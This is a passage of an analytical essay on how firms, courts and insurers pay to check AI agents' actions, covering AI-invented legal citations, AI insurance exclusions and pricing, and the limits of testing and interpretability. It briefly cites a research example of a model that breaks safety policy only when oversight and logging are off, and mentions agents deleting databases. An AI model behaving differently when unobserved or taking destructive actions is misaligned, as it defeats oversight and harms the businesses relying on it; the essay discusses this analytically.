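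Irreversibility has had a clearer effect on what the AI is allowed to do. Nolla started with acne partly because it considers the condition low-risk, and its AI leaves oral drugs to clinicians. The company reduced the need to check the AI's actions by restricting them, as did the software teams that gave their agents read-only access.

Most of the visible review happens because the state requires it. Without the agreements, a licensed clinician would have to make these decisions, so the companies review cases in exchange for permission to use AI. Their voluntary choices would be better evidence of how much review they want. Doctronic can choose to review between 5% and 10% of renewals in its last phase. If it chose 10% for blood thinners and 5% for vitamins, that would suggest that the severity of possible harm affects how much it is willing to spend on review, though the reason could be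 liability for that harm.

Malpractice law passes some of the cost of lasting harm to the company, because a permanent injury usually leads to higher damages than a rash. Nolla's agreement also forbids the company to disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of service. But an uninsured start-up with $5 million would lose no more from a $50 million judgment than from a $5 million one, so it has little financial reason to pay for a check that prevents only the worst injuries. An insurer that would have to pay the larger judgment has a financial reason to want the check, and could make it a condition of cover.

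## AI-written court filings

Court filings already have a check before the action, because a lawyer, or a person acting without one, has to sign them. Until then, an AI-written brief is a draft. If it cites a case that doesn't exist, someone can look the case up and delete the sentence within minutes. After filing, the same sentence is a false statement to a court. The signer can correct the filing but can't undo the false statement, and the judge may respond with a fine, a suspension or a published opinion that names the signer.

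In its *LNU v. Blanche* order (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, also treated signing and filing a false citation as the violation, rather than drafting it. It generally doesn't matter whether the error came from AI or from a person.

### From draft to suspension

Mike Singh Sethi's law firm represented three people seeking asylum. Law graduates who were not yet licensed wrote the legal arguments in the firm's briefs. Sethi signed this brief, but he and his colleague William Rounds did not normally check the writers' citations. They said the firm banned generative AI and required the writers to check the citations themselves.

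The opening brief cited two cases that never existed and attributed invented quotations to two real ones. The government's lawyers did not point this out in their reply. Both sides then asked to have the case decided without a hearing, but the court refused. Rounds found the invented cases only while preparing for the hearing.

Sethi asked to correct the brief. He called the two citations "typographical errors" and offered real cases with similar names, but neither supported his argument. At the hearing in October 2025, Rounds told the judges three times that nobody had used AI, then conceded that someone might have. Both lawyers later accepted that AI was probably the source.

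The two lawyers' clients won in November 2025. Seven months later, the court fined each lawyer $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. They had to send the order to their clients, opposing lawyers and judges in every pending case. For two years, the firm must state in each filing, under penalty of perjury, whether anyone used AI and certify that the citations are real.

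The judges said the penalty was severe because the lawyers had been repeatedly dishonest. They wrote that a lighter one might have been enough if the lawyers had admitted the problem and apologised when they asked to correct the brief. An early admission can therefore partly undo the damage from a false filing. Courts can accept replacement citations, but in the Ninth Circuit the lawyer must also disclose that the originals were false and explain how they got into the brief.

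Two other cases from 2026 went differently. In the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a court-appointed lawyer drafted a criminal appeal with CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal database Westlaw. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, Will (2026) ordered a Delaware lawyer to explain false citations in a dispute over legal fees. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes the outcome.

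| | *LNU* | *Farris* | *Leiske* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was supposed to check the citations | Unlicensed brief writers | Unnamed staff and the lawyer | A junior lawyer and a paralegal |
| Who noticed the errors | A lawyer at the same firm | The judges | Opposing lawyers, five days after filing |
| First response | Called them typing errors | Admitted using AI and took responsibility | Admitted using AI, removed quotation marks but kept false claims |
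| Penalty | $2,500 each and six months' suspension | No pay for the appeal, removal from the case, possible discipline | $2,500 |
| Effect on the client | Won | Appeal delayed | Won |

The client in *Farris* can get almost everything back, since a new lawyer will write new briefs. But he is appealing a prison sentence, and if it proves too long, he cannot get back the time he served during the delay. The clients in the other two cases seem to have lost little. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

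Sometimes clients lose their lawyers through no fault of their own. In a Mississippi case that the law firm Steptoe describes, both sides filed invented citations and the judge removed all four lawyers. Errors can also harm people outside the case. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) notes that judges' orders are among the documented cases of AI error, and other lawyers may rely on such an order before anyone corrects it.

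### What Charlotin's database counts

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the best-known list of these cases. It had 2,334 entries by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). The list includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, and discussed the AI use more than in passing. It leaves out allegations, apart from some suspected errors in judges' own decisions. An entry may record only a warning.

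Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 American entries on October 12. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them (59%) and lawyers for 587 (39%). The lawyers' entries rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

The number of new cases may be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI. But courts can take months to rule, as they did in *LNU* and *Leiske*, so a fall in decisions partly reflects older briefs. Charlotin may also still find more decisions from recent months, and judges could be writing less about a problem that has become familiar.

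None of these figures is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Suppose American lawyers had filed two million AI-assisted documents and people without lawyers had filed 200,000. The database would then contain about three cases per 10,000 documents from lawyers and 44 per 10,000 from everyone else. If the two totals were swapped, the same case counts would give lawyers the higher rate.

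Researchers have estimated parts of the missing total. *The New Pro Se* (2026) examined federal complaints from people representing themselves in civil rights and certain other cases. Excluding complaints on standard forms, it flagged 13.9% of recent ones as AI-drafted, after subtracting the share its method would have flagged before such tools existed. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork* reports a study from MIT and the University of Southern California that found AI text in one complaint in five. Both figures cover complaints, which open a case, not the later briefs and motions where the problems in *LNU*, *Farris* and *Leiske* arose.

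The number of errors is uncertain too. An invented citation enters the database only if someone notices it and a judge writes about it. The government's lawyers missed, or at least didn't mention, those in *LNU*. In July 2025 Charlotin told NPR he suspected there were "many, many, many more" cases than he had found (MPR News, 2025). He now says there aren't that many, all things considered. Both statements could be true if AI-assisted filings number in the millions.

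### How often the tools are wrong

Courts still cite a Stanford study in which Varun Magesh and colleagues put questions to legal research tools in 2024. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports the study's error rates as 17% to 33%. Those rates include answers that cited real cases but misdescribed the law. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West &amp; Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the study appears to have tested older versions of the products. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit was not aware of any newer independent figures.

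In a newer test of general chatbots, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference number.

| Model | False citations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 25% |
| GPT-4o, best version (mid-2024) | 1.23% |
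| GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | 6.57% |

If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of at least one being false at the best GPT-4o rate, and a 74% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which are harder to check. But GPT-5.1 is a year old, so the test doesn't disprove Charlotin's view that current models are better.

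A model connected to a legal database should be less likely to invent cases, but it can still misstate real ones. Every case cited in the *Farris* briefs existed, but CoCounsel had invented quotations and described one decision that upheld a longer sentence as striking it down. The Ninth Circuit considers such errors potentially more dangerous in the long run than invented cases, because a reader may have to study the decision to notice them.

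*Commit or Abstain?* describes a similar case after *Farris*, in which a federal court in October 2026 reviewed filings whose author admitted taking claims from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. In Vaquill's count, 30 to 40 of the 587 entries for lawyers name a product sold to lawyers, and about 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model. These counts aren't enough to tell which kind of tool is safer, because most entries don't identify the tool and nobody has published how much lawyers use each one.

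### What firms buy

Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs, added some misstatements that AI had written, and had models look for them. The best system, which used GPT-5 and could search legal databases, caught 84% of the errors. It caught 83% of misstated holdings but only 53% of wrong page references.

Its published scores also imply that about three in five of its warnings were wrong, even though a quarter of the citations in the test contained errors. In a real brief with fewer errors, an even larger share of warnings would be false. Someone has to review the warnings, as with the checks on payments. Some failures came from limited access to court records, which gives companies that own legal databases an advantage in selling checkers.

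Charlotin offers a citation checker, PelAIkan. TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) found in June that PelAIkan was free for three documents a month, but the link to its paid prices was broken. A lawyer who files up to three briefs a month could check them for free, so price can't be the only obstacle to using a checker. Nobody appears to have published how many firms use citation checkers, and no malpractice insurer appears to have published a requirement to use one.

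The cases are better evidence of what firms do. After the court challenged its briefs, Sethi's firm hired a licensed lawyer to read every brief its writers produce. Even a modest salary would be many times the $5,000 in fines, so the firm was presumably more concerned about the threat to its licences than about the fines. It chose a person over a citation checker, though a lawyer may also catch weak arguments that a checker would miss.

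Brinsa reports that Richards, Layton & Finger, the firm in *Leiske*, already had an AI policy requiring experienced lawyers to review AI output, and that more than 200 employees had completed training. Richard Rollo, who signed the brief, chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was running a trial of the AI search tool he used. The precautions didn't prevent the errors, but because of those precautions the judge spared the firm and fined only Rollo. Training can therefore be worth buying as protection against liability even if it doesn't make filings more accurate.

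Research tools are weaker evidence of demand for assurance. The lawyer in *Farris* acquired CoCounsel in August 2025 and used it to write a first draft, so he wanted speed at least as much as accuracy. A better test would be whether a firm runs a checker on its court briefs but not on internal memos of similar length and importance. If it did, the likely reason would be that it can still correct a memo.

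### Why a cheap check doesn't happen

Checking that a cited case exists costs much less than checking that it supports the argument. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and the lawyer's time costs $300 an hour. Looking up every case, at two minutes each, costs $200. Reading every decision, at half an hour each, costs $3,000. The Ninth Circuit requires lawyers to do this reading, so a lawyer who saves ten hours by having AI write the brief may have to spend those ten hours checking it.

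Fines alone give lawyers little reason to pay for the $200 check. In Vaquill's count, only 158 of the 587 entries for lawyers include a dollar figure, and the median is $3,000. At GPT-5.1's error rate, the check would pay for itself only if more than about one in 11 briefs with false citations led to a $3,000 fine. ComplexDiscovery puts penalties in the first quarter of 2026 at about $145,000. That averages about $314 across Charlotin's 462 cases from that quarter, though the two totals may not cover the same cases.

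The risk of suspension can justify more checking. If a six-month suspension would cost a lawyer $100,000, a 3% risk of it would justify the full $3,000 of reading. But the risk is hard to estimate because courts differ. According to the law firm Kegler Brown, the Sixth and Seventh Circuits agree that lawyers must verify AI's work but disagree on how harshly to punish those who don't.

People other than the filer bear much of the loss from invented citations. In an Oklahoma case covered by Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026), a school district's lawyers sought $7,000 for dealing with a self-represented man's invented citations, but the judge fined him $500. Opponents and judges therefore have their own reasons to want a citation checker. Opponents also gain an advantage by finding an error, so those who read briefs may be more eager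 to pay for a checker than those who write them.

Liu and colleagues found that lawyers often tell courts they ran out of time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a local lawyer in a Delaware federal case said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that he had broken the rules too but fined only the other two lawyers. Time pressure is a convenient excuse, though, and it doesn't fit *Farris* well. The lawyer in that case spent six hours working on the AI's draft, which was long enough to look up every quotation.

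Misplaced confidence is a better explanation. He had practised for 40 years, didn't know the tool well and had bought it from a trusted supplier. In all three cases the signer also left checking to someone more junior. Sethi's ban on AI may have made this seem safer, although the judges didn't believe the ban explained the lawyers' later denials. Each firm officially had a check, so a vendor would have had to persuade it that the check wasn't working.

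How lawyers are paid may matter as well. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society found that filings with invented material usually come from the plaintiff's side. Plaintiffs' lawyers often earn a share of the winnings, so unlike lawyers paid by the hour, they can't bill for extra hours of reading. But plaintiffs may simply use AI more.

Looking up a case may be expensive for people without lawyers. According to Liu and colleagues, they lack subscriptions to commercial databases and often don't know that AI invents cases. They also have no law licence to lose if they file an invented case. A free checker built into the court's filing system would reach them just before they file, while an error is still easy to fix.

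Lawmakers and bar officials are instead mostly adding to the signer's duties. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, California's State Bar has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, and Texas has proposed that signers vouch that their citations and quotations aren't fabricated. These rules would make it harder for lawyers to claim ignorance, but they could still sign without checking.

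## Insurance for what agents do

A lawyer can sign a brief without checking it, but an insurer can ask for evidence that work was checked before it agrees to pay for mistakes. Insurance itself doesn't prevent or reverse a mistake, but it can compensate the company for the loss. If an agent mistakenly sends $2,000 to a stranger, the insurer can reimburse the company, but the stranger still has the money.

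A company insured against what its AI agents do has less reason to pay for assurance, but its insurer has more, and can refuse to sell a policy without tests, logs or a certificate. The effect of insurance on total demand for assurance therefore depends on the policy terms. In 2026, many insurers were removing cover for AI.

### Exclusions in ordinary policies

General liability insurance typically pays if a company injures someone or damages their property. In January 2026, Verisk's ISO unit, which writes standard wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force across 49 states by the middle of the year.

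*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's summaries of three exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as libel) "arising out of" generative AI. A second applies only to personal and advertising injury, and a third only to injuries and damage from a company's products or finished work. The summaries don't distinguish reversible from irreversible harm, but bodily injuries can be permanent, so the broadest exclusion removes cover for some of the worst harm an agent could do.

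In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what these exclusions cover. For example, if a chatbot drafts a warehouse schedule, a manager approves it and an overtired worker crashes a forklift, the insurer and the company could disagree about whether the injury arose out of AI.

Insurers may be excluding AI from policies because they can't yet price the risk. They don't seem to be reacting to a wave of claims. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). If pricing is the problem, evaluation companies could help by supplying the evidence insurers lack.

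An exclusion should also make assurance more valuable to customers who know about it, since they now bear the loss. But Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to give insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, told Hinton that most companies have lost protection without realising it. She also cautioned that insurers don't always apply the exclusions they file, so the 2,369 records don't show how many customers have lost cover. Customers who do notice an exclusion may have trouble replacing the cover. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) found no replacement in August from "admitted" insurers, those licensed by the customer's state.

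### Cyber policies that expect an intruder

Cyber insurance covers costs such as lost business and data recovery, but most policies require a specific security event, such as unauthorised access (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). If a company lets an agent tidy its customer records and the agent deletes the wrong ones, nobody has broken in, so the insurer might refuse to pay even though the damage is the same as after an attack. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) uses the PocketOS deletion to raise this problem. MSIG, QBE and Beazley are among the insurers reviewing their policy wording.

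The usual security precautions may not help much either. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026 and judged that no standard cyber control would have helped in 329 of them (92%). As with payments, confirming which agent is acting doesn't show whether its decision is right. The 92% figure reflects one person's judgments about incidents that made the news, and Kenneally has a business interest in the conclusion. But if it is roughly right, insurers that want to reduce losses caused by agents will have to ask for something closer to evaluation or a pre-action check.

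### Specialist policies and the tests behind them

The reinsurer Munich Re launched aiSure, the first insurance for AI errors, at the end of 2018. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that few customers bought it at first. Several specialists now compete with Munich Re and test AI systems before insuring them.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) has written a standard for agents, AIUC-1, with 51 requirements. The voice AI company ElevenLabs says it was the first to have an active insurance policy backed by this standard. Its agents underwent 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, including tests for false answers and unauthorised actions. Armilla sells policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, and its prices depend on a technical review of each AI system, according to Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*.

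| Insurer | Highest published limit | Tests | Named customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | $50 million | Certification under AIUC-1 | ElevenLabs |
| Armilla | $25 million per customer, $5 million per model | Technical review; each policy includes independent certification | MKIII (loan decisions) |
| Munich Re, with the insurer Mosaic | €15 million at first | Review of how the developer built the model, stress tests, and results over time and for different subsets of data | Barker (valuing luxury assets) and Qumata (health risk), under Munich Re's own cover |

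AIUC's limit is the company's own 2025 claim, reported in Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The Mosaic limit comes from *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026), and the list of what Munich Re reviews comes from one of its presentations (Munich Re, 2023). None of these insurers appears to publish premiums, so we can't tell how much a customer saves by having a safer agent.

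Insurance creates some demand for evaluation, but perhaps not for independent vendors. Armilla and AIUC build testing or certification into what they sell. One review by an insurer can also replace many trials by customers. Munich Re markets aiSure partly as a way to satisfy customers who would otherwise want long trials before buying an AI product. If 50 such customers would each spend $20,000 on a trial, and a $100,000 review by the insurer satisfies them all, total spending on evaluation falls from $1 million to $100,000.

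A company that wants a certificate has a reason to prefer a lenient test. AIUC has a reason to be strict, because claims against agents it has certified would hurt its own business. The strength of that incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than passing on to the insurers behind its policies.

### What specialist policies leave out

The cover Armilla lists publicly is mostly for claims by third parties. If an agent deleted its owner's database, the policy might cover the customers' losses but not the owner's cost of rebuilding the data. Munich Re says aiSure can also cover a company's own losses, so it fits that kind of accident better.

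Some cover depends on an agent's measured performance. In one of Armilla's illustrative cases, a procurement agent's accuracy falls below a level set in the policy, the agent orders from the wrong suppliers, and clients claim their extra costs. The cover from Mosaic and Munich Re also uses automatic performance triggers, according to The Royal Gazette. These policies create demand for monitoring because someone has to keep measuring the agent's performance.

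However, average accuracy is a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. An agent that handles 10,000 orders correctly and then deletes the order database is still more than 99.99% accurate, so a policy that pays only when accuracy falls below 98% would pay nothing. This cover suits frequent errors of limited size, many of which can be compensated for anyway.

Newer products target agents more directly. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reports that Cowbell announced a policy in November for American businesses whose agents act on their behalf. Harbor, a start-up with $10 million in funding, wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Because Harbor would also be the insurer, it may have to pay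 for errors its check misses, while a vendor that sells only the check risks at most losing a customer.

### Pricing an agent's actions one by one

An insurer that wants to charge more for dangerous work needs some way to measure the danger. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose "trace-economic underwriting", which sets a premium from the agent's trace (the record of its actions), the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. It scores each action as follows:

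*action score = irreversibility × weighted sum of (reach, uncertainty, timing, attribution)*

Reach is how much the action could affect, uncertainty is how unsure the agent seems, timing is how far into the task the action comes, and attribution is how clearly the logs would link a loss to the agent. Clear attribution raises the score because the insurer would be more likely to have to pay.

Irreversibility runs from 0 to 1 and multiplies all the other factors, so an action that changes nothing has a total score of zero. The default is 0 for reading a file, 0.10 for editing one under version control, 0.80 for sending an email, 0.90 for a completed financial transaction and 1.00 for a permanent deletion. A recoverable deletion gets 0.70, which looks high because reliable recovery would eliminate nearly all of the loss. Xu and colleagues tell users to change the defaults where backups make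 recovery easier.

Three more formulas turn the action scores into a premium. The default values are:

*run score = 0.6 × average action score + 0.4 × average of the worst fifth of scores*

*chance of a claim = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3 − 6 × run score))*

*premium = 1.05 × expected claim + 0.3 × average loss in the worst 5% of cases + $50*

In the paper's example, an agent fixes how a program reads dates and then runs a migration, which rewrites records in a live database. About $29,200 is at stake.

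| Action | Irreversibility | Score | Chance of a claim so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six searches and file reads | 0 | 0 | 4.7% |
| Edit to the program | 0.15 | 0.081 | 5.9% |
| Test run | 0 | 0 | 5.9% |
| Migration of the live database | 0.90 | 0.621 | 22.6% |
| Check of the result | 0 | 0 | 22.1% |

The expected claim is 22.1% of $29,200, or $6,453. Xu and colleagues put the average loss in the worst 5% of cases at $18,327, which gives a premium of $12,324. Few companies would pay that much to fix some dates, so a buyer would want to make the task safer first.

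Under this method, an intervention is justified if it would reduce the expected claim by at least as much as it costs. Xu and colleagues assume that an engineer's review costs $80. If the review reduced the expected claim by 80%, it would save about $5,160, so the agent should wait for the engineer.

Now suppose the company could roll the migration back, which would lower its irreversibility to perhaps 0.20. By the same arithmetic, the chance of a claim falls to about 7% and the expected claim to about $2,040. The review is still worthwhile because it avoids about $1,630. But if the amount at stake were between about $450 and $1,430, the rule would call for a review only if the company could not roll the migration back.

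Some of the paper's arithmetic is doubtful. The worst fifth of ten actions is two actions, but the example uses only the worst score. Averaging the worst two would cut the final chance of a claim to about 13%, so the migration would no longer trigger the example's automatic alert, which requires more than 15%. The $18,327 also seems too low. If 22% of such runs cause a loss averaging $29,200, the average loss in the worst 5% must be at least $29,200. The two corrections nearly cancel out, leaving a premium of about $12,800.

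### How far the results can be trusted

Xu and colleagues tested the pricing on 25,000 synthetic episodes, with customers ranging from analysts who only read files to financial firms with average assets of $250,000. When everyone was charged the same premium for the same AI product, the premium differed from the expected loss by an average of $17,700, compared with $569 under the new method.

This comparison was easy to win because a single price for analysts and financial firms is bound to be wrong for both. The simulation also generated most of the risk factors from the same hidden failure rate that the method had to estimate, so the scores were certain to track that rate. Real agents' actions may reveal much less about how likely they are to fail.

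Irreversibility was the most important factor in the formula. Without it, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings of risk fell from 0.948 to 0.751, while removing reach or uncertainty made little difference. But the formula multiplies everything by irreversibility, which partly explains its larger effect. In the simulated data, "irreversibility" was also another noisy copy of the failure rate. The result therefore can't show that irreversible actions cause greater losses in practice.

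On 5,000 real coding runs, the method predicted whether the agent would fail its task only a little better than chance (it scored 0.637, where 0.5 is chance). A failed coding task is also not the same as an insured loss.

A second experiment used 1,000 real coding runs to compare ways of deciding when to intervene. The first row follows from the 72% reduction that Xu and colleagues report for their rule.

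| When to intervene | Share of runs affected | Average loss in the worst 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Before any deletion, database change or financial action | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| When a panel of AI models recommends it | 51.3% | About $3,100 |
| When the claim avoided exceeds the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The rule did better than a simple list of dangerous actions and interrupted fewer runs. Better pricing alone did not help in these worst cases, because a premium only determines who pays for the loss.

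The agents' actions were real, but there was no history of insurance claims for agents, so Xu and colleagues used fixed rules, informed by public incidents, to assign each run a hypothetical customer and loss. They also assumed how much of the loss an intervention would prevent. The 72% would be considerably smaller if engineers were as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's coding study. Coding work dominated the sample, and only 41 of the 1,000 runs were assigned to financial firms, where irreversible actions may be most costly.

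Experts reviewed 300 of the runs and left 295 of the labels unchanged, but the second reviewer was checking labels that a first reviewer had suggested. The reviewers fully endorsed the reasoning behind the loss in 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. Xu and colleagues accept that the audit doesn't confirm the size of the losses, and they present the results as a comparison of policies, not as premiums an insurer could charge.

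### Discounts, conditions and moral hazard

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. How much moral hazard reduces demand for a check depends on the insurance policy. For example, a company's agent might make ten irreversible mistakes a year, each costing $10,000, and a check would prevent eight of them.

| Policy | What the check saves the company each year |
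|---|---|
| None | $80,000 |
| Full cover at a fixed premium | Nothing |
| Fixed premium, but the company pays the first $2,000 of each loss | $16,000 |
| Full cover at a premium that falls with expected claims | $80,000 |
| Cover only for companies that use the check | Whatever the cover is worth to the company |

The last kind of policy could create more demand for assurance tools than having no insurance. Armilla says that large customers now ask AI vendors for proof of insurance. A vendor that would lose a $500,000 contract without insurance might buy a check that prevents only $80,000 in losses. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often require certain steps for certification.

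An insurer can lower a premium to reflect lower expected claims only if it can see the company's precautions. If the company gives its agent access to the live database after the policy begins, continuous monitoring or a log that the company can't edit would reveal the change, but a test done before the policy began would not. Xu and colleagues also warn that insured companies may move their agents into riskier work, and suggest requiring customers to disclose the task, the transaction limits and how much the agent can affect live systems. Such a requirement would give companies a reason to buy monitoring even if they see no other use for it.

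Irreversibility matters to insurers because they pay for covered losses that can't be recovered. In the earlier payment example, an insurer covering the unrecovered loss could gain 20 times as much from a check on the irrecoverable payment as from a check on the one that is 95% recoverable. If premiums for payments of the same size were higher when less of the money could be recovered, that would be good evidence that irreversibility raises the value of assurance.

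Xu and colleagues' simulations suggest that checks can also make insurance possible. When they assumed that insurers had to charge heavily to cover extreme losses, insurance was worth buying in 51.5% of synthetic episodes without interventions and 67.5% with the best choice of interventions. In the real coding runs, the share rose only from 83.6% to 83.9%. Insurance and assurance may therefore reinforce each other mainly where the possible losses are large.

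### When one model fails everywhere

Insurers rely on claims being mostly independent. A fire in one city doesn't start fires in others, so an insurer that covers 100,000 houses can predict its annual claims fairly well. But thousands of companies may use the same AI model, and a faulty update could make all their agents fail in the same week.

Suppose claims average $500 per customer in a normal year, but each year there is a 1% chance that a bad update raises the average to $50,000. Over many years the average is $995, so a premium of $1,500 looks profitable. An insurer with 100,000 customers would collect $150 million a year but owe $5 billion in a bad year.

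Signing up more customers doesn't help, because the bill grows as fast as the premiums. Xu and colleagues prove that, as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

*q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²*

where q is the chance of a shared failure, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the average claims in normal and bad years. With independent claims the variance would approach zero. In this example, the standard deviation stays at about $4,900 per customer however many customers the insurer has. With a million customers, the bad year would cost $50 billion, more than three times the nearly $15 billion that Munich Re estimates the global cyber insurance market was worth in 2025.

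Insurers can cap what they pay each customer, but a cap doesn't limit how many customers claim at once. They can also pass part of the risk to reinsurers, who face the same problem if they cover several insurers whose customers use the same model. Xu and colleagues think private insurers could cover ordinary mistakes, while pooled or public funds cover shared failures. Similarly, Kenneally told Hinton that specialist policies mostly suit frequent, limited losses.

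Even without a shared failure, premiums set by the formula in the migration example covered claims and running costs in only 23.8% of the portfolios Xu and colleagues simulated. When they raised the charge for extreme losses from 0.3 to 1.0 times the worst-case average, that share rose to 79.8%, but fewer customers bought cover.

Shared failures could nevertheless give insurers an unusually strong reason to pay for evaluation. Cutting the chance of a bad update from 1% to 0.5% would save each customer in the example about $250 a year on average, which wouldn't pay for much testing, but an insurer covering all 100,000 customers would save about $25 million a year. Xu and colleagues suggest reassessing the risk after each major model upgrade, which would make evaluation a recurring expense.

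Insurers could also ask customers to adopt new model versions at different times, much as software teams release code in stages. They might also refuse to rely on an automated check that runs on the same model as the agent, since a bad update could disable the check just when every customer needs it.

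## Interpretability products

Insurers and companies mostly judge an agent by testing it, but tests give weak evidence about rare failures. If a system fails at rate *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

A company can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000 after 3,000 tests without a failure. It needs about 300,000 such tests to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000.

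Suppose an agent makes 100,000 payments a year of $2,000 each. After 3,000 clean tests, it could still make up to 100 mistaken payments a year. Those would cost the company $200,000 if it could recover none of the money, and $10,000 if it could recover 95%. Only a company with irrecoverable payments would seriously consider running 300,000 tests, which would cost $150,000 at 50 cents each and might need repeating after a model update.

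Recoverability also affects how cheaply a company can learn from real use. Discovering a rare error by letting the agent work costs $100 if payments are 95% recoverable, but $2,000 if they are irrecoverable.

Tests must also resemble real use. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that breaks a safety policy only when oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70 out of 100. If a company always tests with logging on, even 300,000 tests won't reveal this failure. Someone who could read the rule from the model's internal workings would find it without testing under those conditions. This is the main argument for paying to understand a model, and it is strongest where mistakes can't be undone, because a company can't rely on learning from them.

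Finding one dangerous mechanism in a model is easier than showing that there are no others. An interpretability tool would need to explain nearly everything relevant in the model to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Read-only access prevents deletions even if no one understands the model.

Researchers disagree about how close they are to such an understanding. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises an argument by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. He thinks researchers have misread structures that only look tangled. For example, a neuron that responds to both cars and cats turned out to detect a V shape common to both. Chris Potts of Stanford called the argument little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01%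 of a leading model's workings. If Hilton is even roughly right, nobody can yet inspect a model and certify that it has no rare failures.

### Predicting behaviour from the inside

An interpretability tool could still be worth buying if it predicted behaviour better than ordinary testing. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI investigator looked for odd responses, mostly to real users' prompts, and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In 26 of 30 attempts at one prompt, Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of numbers a piece of code would produce. When the investigator renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

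These edits became test questions. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original conversation and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behaviour. The right answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by at most 15. Opus either worked from the conversation alone or could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

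- A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's internal activity into features, each with a short description.
- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about that activity.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes the activity in ordinary sentences.

None of the tools improved the predictions for either model studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better prompts and settings for the tools. The tools corrected some predictions but misled Opus on others. The natural-language autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but it explicitly connected them as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

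Interpretability products face strong competition from ordinary experiments. A full investigation by editing prompts cost $1 to $2 and measured the effect directly. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt instead of predicting the result. A company can likewise test an agent directly if it has a sandbox, where even a deletion does no harm.

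The comparison doesn't settle the argument about rare failures, though. An edit counted as a yes only if it changed how often a behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, so the behaviour had to be common in at least one version of the prompt. A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs would not have qualified.

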